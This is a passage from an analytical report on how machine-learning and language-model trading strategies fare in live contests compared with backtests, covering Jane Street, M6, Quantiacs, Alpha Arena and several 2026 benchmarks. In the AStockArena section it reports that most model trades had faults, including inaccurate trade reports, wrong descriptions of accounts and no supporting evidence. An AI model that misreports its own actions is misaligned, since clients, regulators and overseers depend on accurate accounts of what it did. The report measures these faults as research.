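If the forecasts were correctly scaled, that score corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 between forecasts and outcomes. With normally distributed outcomes, a model with that correlation predicts the direction correctly about 53% of the time. This could be valuable to a firm that makes a huge number of forecasts and has low trading costs. Nobody outside Jane Street can calculate the profit, though, because the outcomes are disguised and the contest involved no trades.

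The deadline fixed each entrant's code, but the code could keep training the model as outcomes arrived. *What actually matters in Jane Street's prediction problems*, a 2026 summary of entrants' write-ups, lists how much each part of one leading entry, by E. Volkova, added to its score on historical data (*What actually matters in Jane Street’s prediction problems* (2026)):

| Component | Gain in score |
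|---|---|
| Updating the model every day | 0.0080 |
| Extra features, such as market averages | about 0.0030 |
| Predicting several outcomes at once | about 0.0020 |
| Averaging six models | 0.0007 |

Daily updating added more than the other three components combined. Continual updates also did better in Dasari's simulations, described earlier, but those used no market data, a gap that Volkova's result partly fills. However, Volkova compared daily updates with a model that never changes, not with scheduled retraining. The gains were also measured on validation data, on which an entrant can make many attempts. Comparing the same model with and without updates over the six months after the deadline would provide stronger evidence.

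In the M6 competition, which ran for 48 weeks until 3 February 2023, teams could submit both new forecasts and a portfolio for each of 12 four-week periods. The forecasts gave the probability that each of 100 shares and exchange-traded funds would finish in the top fifth of returns, the next fifth, and so on. The portfolio was made up of the same assets. The benchmark forecast gave each fifth a probability of 20%, and the benchmark portfolio held all 100 assets in equal amounts.

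Of 163 teams, 38 beat the benchmark on forecasting, 47 beat it on risk-adjusted return, and 11 did both (*The M6 forecasting competition* (2023)). If the two were unrelated, about 11 teams would be expected to do both (38 × 47 / 163). Across the field, teams that forecast better than the benchmark were therefore no more likely than the others to beat it on risk-adjusted return. Beating the benchmark is a crude measure, though, and could hide a relation among the very best forecasters.

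*Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (2024), an analysis by one M6 entrant, offers a convincing reason why a more accurate forecast may not help an investor. Individual shares finish in the top and bottom fifths more often than funds do, because funds are diversified and move less. A forecaster can gain accuracy just by knowing this. Suppose a volatile share has probabilities of 30%, 15%, 10%, 15% and 30% for the five groups. M6 used the ranked probability score, which averages the squared differences between forecast and actual cumulative probabilities, so lower is better. Someone who knows the true probabilities scores 0.183 on average for this share, compared with 0.188 for the benchmark forecast of 20% for each group. The forecast is better, but it gives no reason to buy the share or bet against it, because the share is as likely to finish at the top as at the bottom.

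The investment results show little sign of lasting skill. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (2024) finds that 58% of teams lost money and that $100 became $97.60 on average. Many share prices fell in 2022, so monthly comparisons with the benchmark are better evidence of skill than the losses alone. Fifteen teams exactly matched the benchmark's daily returns. If each of the other 148 had had an even chance of beating it each month, about 11 would have done so in at least nine of the 12 months. Only four did, one of them in 11 months.

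The teams with the best and worst returns also tended to track the benchmark indices less closely, as one would expect if they had simply made larger bets that differed from the market. M6 sent no orders to an exchange, so its results do not measure how much a real investor would have lost in executing the trades.

### Strategies frozen before a contest

*Machine Traders, Human Behavior, and Model (Mis)Specification* (Guecioueur, 2023) compares expected and later results more directly. It covers 12 contests that Quantiacs, an online platform, ran between 2014 and 2019. Investors wrote programs to trade 88 futures contracts and tested the programs on past data. Once a contest began, they could not change the code or override its trades. Quantiacs then ran the programs on new prices for about three months, with simulated trades and transaction costs. The three winners received 10% of the profits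 on investments of $1 million, $750,000 and $500,000, so entrants had good reason to try hard.

| | Backtest | Contest period |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest median Sharpe ratio in any contest | 0.38 | −1.21 |
| Highest median Sharpe ratio in any contest | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Contests with a positive median | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Twelve three-month contests cover only three years of market history, so chance could explain some of the fall. A three-month Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2. If the true median ratio were 0.8, near the middle of the backtest range, and all entrants in a contest shared the same luck, the median would be positive in about two-thirds of contests. It would be positive in four or fewer of the 12 only about 2% of the time. If the true ratio were zero, this would happen about 19% of the time. The contests are therefore fairly good evidence that the backtests were too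 optimistic, but they do not show that the typical strategy was bound to lose money.

Chance could also account for much of the difference between winners and losers. In most contests, the investor at the 75th percentile had a Sharpe ratio 2 to 3 higher than the investor at the 25th. With a standard error of 2, that gap would be about 2.7 even if the strategies were independent and equally good. Guecioueur found that the top tenth of entrants always had a positive ratio and exceeded 1.4 in ten contests, but some entrants would do that well by luck. Most strategies probably shared some exposure to the same markets, which would narrow the spread from luck, so the comparison does not rule out real differences in skill.

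The evidence that experience helps is stronger, because it comes from tracking the same investors across contests. Guecioueur found that their later programs did better, both in backtests and on new prices. After the seventh contest, Quantiacs added economic indicators such as unemployment. Beginners gained nothing overall, and their programs reacted most to indicators that appear often in news and books. Experienced investors with the indicators had Sharpe ratios more than 2 higher than equally experienced investors without them. However, the two groups competed in different years, and there were only seven contests before the change and five after it, so a difference of that size is uncertain.

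A forward test can also reveal a bug. *Numerai* (kenfus, 2025) describes entering a tournament run by the hedge fund of the same name, in which participants submit forecasts based on disguised market data. The models scored very well in validation but inconsistently on new data. kenfus compared the two sets of results round by round and traced the problem to a bug in the data preparation. Results improved once training handled the data one market snapshot at a time, as the models do in use. Someone who looked only at the scores on new data might have blamed drift and retrained the model without fixing the bug.

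### Alpha Arena

Language models have had less time to build a record. The best-known test with real money is Alpha Arena, organised by the research firm Nof1. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each of the leading models received $10,000 to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. They had numerical data only and no human help. Six models traded perpetual futures from 18 October to 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives these final balances, from which the returns follow:

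| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −45.6% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −57.9% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −58.7% |

The sources differ on some of these figures. ForkLog notes that the contest's website showed worse results, and Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that GPT-5 lost more than 62%. Both report that only Qwen and DeepSeek made money.

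The ranking depended heavily on the day the contest ended. DeepSeek at one point led with a net gain of more than $13,000, which exceeded its starting capital, but it finished with a gain of only $489. ShiZhen AI (2025) reported in *Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%* that GPT-5 was down 72.5% and Qwen was up 32.4% on 23 October, five days into the contest. By then Qwen had made 22 trades and DeepSeek nine. Only seven of Qwen's trades (31.8%) had made money, so a few large gains had put it in first place.

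Luck alone could produce differences this large. Among six equally skilled traders with independent results, the best and worst returns differ by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. The final gap between Qwen and GPT-5 was 81 percentage points, so a standard deviation of 32% over the 17 days, or about 8% a day, would be enough to produce it. If a coin typically moves by 2.5% a day, a trader can reach that level of risk by borrowing to hold a little over three times the account's value in that coin. DeepSeek's rise and fall suggest that at least one account was even riskier.

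An annualized Sharpe ratio measured over 17 days has a standard error of about 4.6, so only an exceptionally good trader's results could be distinguished from noise.

The combined result is more informative than the ranking. The six accounts started with $60,000 and ended with $42,298, a loss of 30%. If the accounts were independent, their average return would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and a 30% loss would be hard to attribute to bad luck. But they traded the same few coins over the same days, so the true standard error is larger. Alpha Arena is also of little use for measuring the gap between backtest and live results, because Nof1's test had no matching backtest. Yu and colleagues' comparison of simulated and real-money trading, discussed earlier, is more useful.

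### Later tests of language models

In 2026, the University of Hong Kong ran a six-week trading test in which the models chose their own strategies. Qwen again came first, with a return of nearly 10%, but DeepSeek came last with a loss of 15.1%. GPT and GLM roughly broke even. If the ten or so models were equally good, Qwen would have had about a one-in-ten chance of winning again, so its second win is slight evidence of skill. DeepSeek's fall from second to last counts against treating either ranking as a measure of skill. The models had also changed between the two tests.

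Among ten equally skilled, independent traders, the best and worst returns differ by about 3.1 standard deviations on average. Chance alone could therefore produce HKU's gap of 25 percentage points if daily returns had a standard deviation of about 1.5%, which many undiversified accounts exceed.

In HKU's test, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each made more than 1,000 trades. If each trade used a tenth of the account and cost 5 basis points of its value in fees and spread, 1,000 trades would cost 5% of the account in six weeks. HKU observes that more trading did not necessarily bring better returns.

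Other researchers use simulated capital, which allows longer tests and more models. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) is an early benchmark of language models on live market data. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an arena, opened on 19 November 2025, in which each agent has $10,000 of simulated money and can trade US shares every hour. The paper argues that models which explain financial ideas well often fail to turn them into profitable trades. That may be true, but profit or loss in a short contest is a noisy test of it, for the same reasons as in Alpha Arena.

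Such contests may not rank the underlying models. *When Agents Trade* (2025) tested four types of agent on live stock and cryptocurrency prices: a simple agent, one with memory, and two with different approaches to risk. The agent's design affected results more than the model it used. A model that wins with one set of instructions could therefore lose with another, especially if the instructions encourage larger positions.

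Examining individual decisions is one way around the noise in returns. In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 13 models trade Chinese shares in real time and recorded 3,198 decisions. They checked whether the models reported each trade accurately, had evidence for it and described their accounts correctly. Of 1,070 points at which a model traded, 73% had at least one fault, most often a lack of evidence. The rate ranged from 52% for the best model to 91% for the worst.

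These differences are harder to attribute to luck than differences in return. If the trading points were independent and divided equally among the 13 models, each model would have about 82, and chance would produce an average gap of about 16 percentage points between the best and worst. The actual gap was 39 percentage points. When Liu and colleagues replayed the history without the faulty trades, portfolio results changed noticeably. The faulty trades did not necessarily lose money, because a trade with a poor explanation can still succeed, but a firm that has to explain its trades to a regulator or client would have a problem either way.

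*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do the research themselves. Nine leading models built stock-picking strategies for the Chinese market, with feedback only on results from 2022 and 2023. Each then froze one strategy, which the benchmark ran on data from 2024, including trading costs and estimated market impact. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model beat a portfolio holding every stock in the market in equal amounts.

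The models could not see the 2024 data during the task, but the data already existed, so this is a backtest, not a live test. Any memory of 2024 from training should have helped the models, so their failure is stronger evidence against them. But one year is a short period, and an equal-weight portfolio can be hard to beat when small companies do well.

Wang makes a similar point about shared exposure. A live contest gives only one result for each day, whereas a backtest can repeat the same days with different random seeds. Wang found that the agents' decisions did no better than random choices of stock from the same sector on the same day. The agents bought the companies with the most positive news, but they earned just as much in runs without headlines. Ranking them only by total return would have made some of them look skilled at reading news.

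If most models in a contest on one market hold rising technology shares, most will beat cash, and the one that holds the most will probably win. That ranking may reverse when the market falls. A fair comparison should therefore include random portfolios with the same risk as each model's.

### What working firms reveal

The public can inspect contests, but most machine-learning trading takes place inside firms that publish little about it. Firms have good reason to keep profitable models secret, because competitors could copy them, and little to gain by describing failed ones. Jane Street, for example, shared real data in its contest but disguised them to protect its business.

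Firms that seek clients publish results, but usually only the good ones. Suppose 1,000 worthless strategies run for a year. Their measured Sharpe ratios would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 1. If only those above 1 are published, readers see about 160 strategies with an average ratio of 1.5. The public record is then misleading even if all 160 results are accurate. The same selection inflates backtests, but here it applies to real profits.

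Fu's survey of language models in trading found that academic studies report costs and capacity (the amount of money a strategy can handle) inconsistently. A study that omits both may present a strategy as successful when no fund could use it.

Contests with a fixed list of entrants reduce selective disclosure because the losers remain in the table, but one person may still enter many times. Guecioueur's analysis of Quantiacs data excluded two people who had each submitted more than 100 entries to a single contest. The best of 100 independent, worthless entries would be expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of about 5 over three months by luck alone, according to the formula for the best of many trials.

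The evidence on rules-based bank strategies described earlier is still the closest thing to a large comparison of expected and realised results from working institutions. No comparable public records exist for hedge funds' learned models, so outsiders can see that some funds make or lose money but usually cannot tell what their models were expected to earn. The losses of systematic funds in 2025 and 2026 are hard to interpret for the same reason.

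There is good evidence that firms use machine learning in live trading. Jane Street says it builds machine-learning models to aid its trading decisions, and it said its contest data came from markets where it runs automated strategies. A trading firm probably wouldn't keep building these models for years if they were useless. But Jane Street's profits also depend on fast connections, low fees, capital and skilled staff, so they don't show how much the models contribute. Guecioueur cites a 2019 estimate that machine-driven funds managed about 30% of hedge fund assets, but that figure includes funds that follow simple fixed rules.

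St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported on 20 November that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, because agents that run the whole trading process might act outside their instructions and because human relationships have value in trading. Traders have an interest in that conclusion, but their reasons are plausible, particularly for large bond or share orders that a trader negotiates with a dealer, where a relationship can affect the price.

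In Alpha Arena, six models traded real money for 17 days without human intervention. The test showed that a firm can connect an agent to an exchange and let it trade, but four of the six accounts lost more than 40%, which few investment firms would accept from a human trader.
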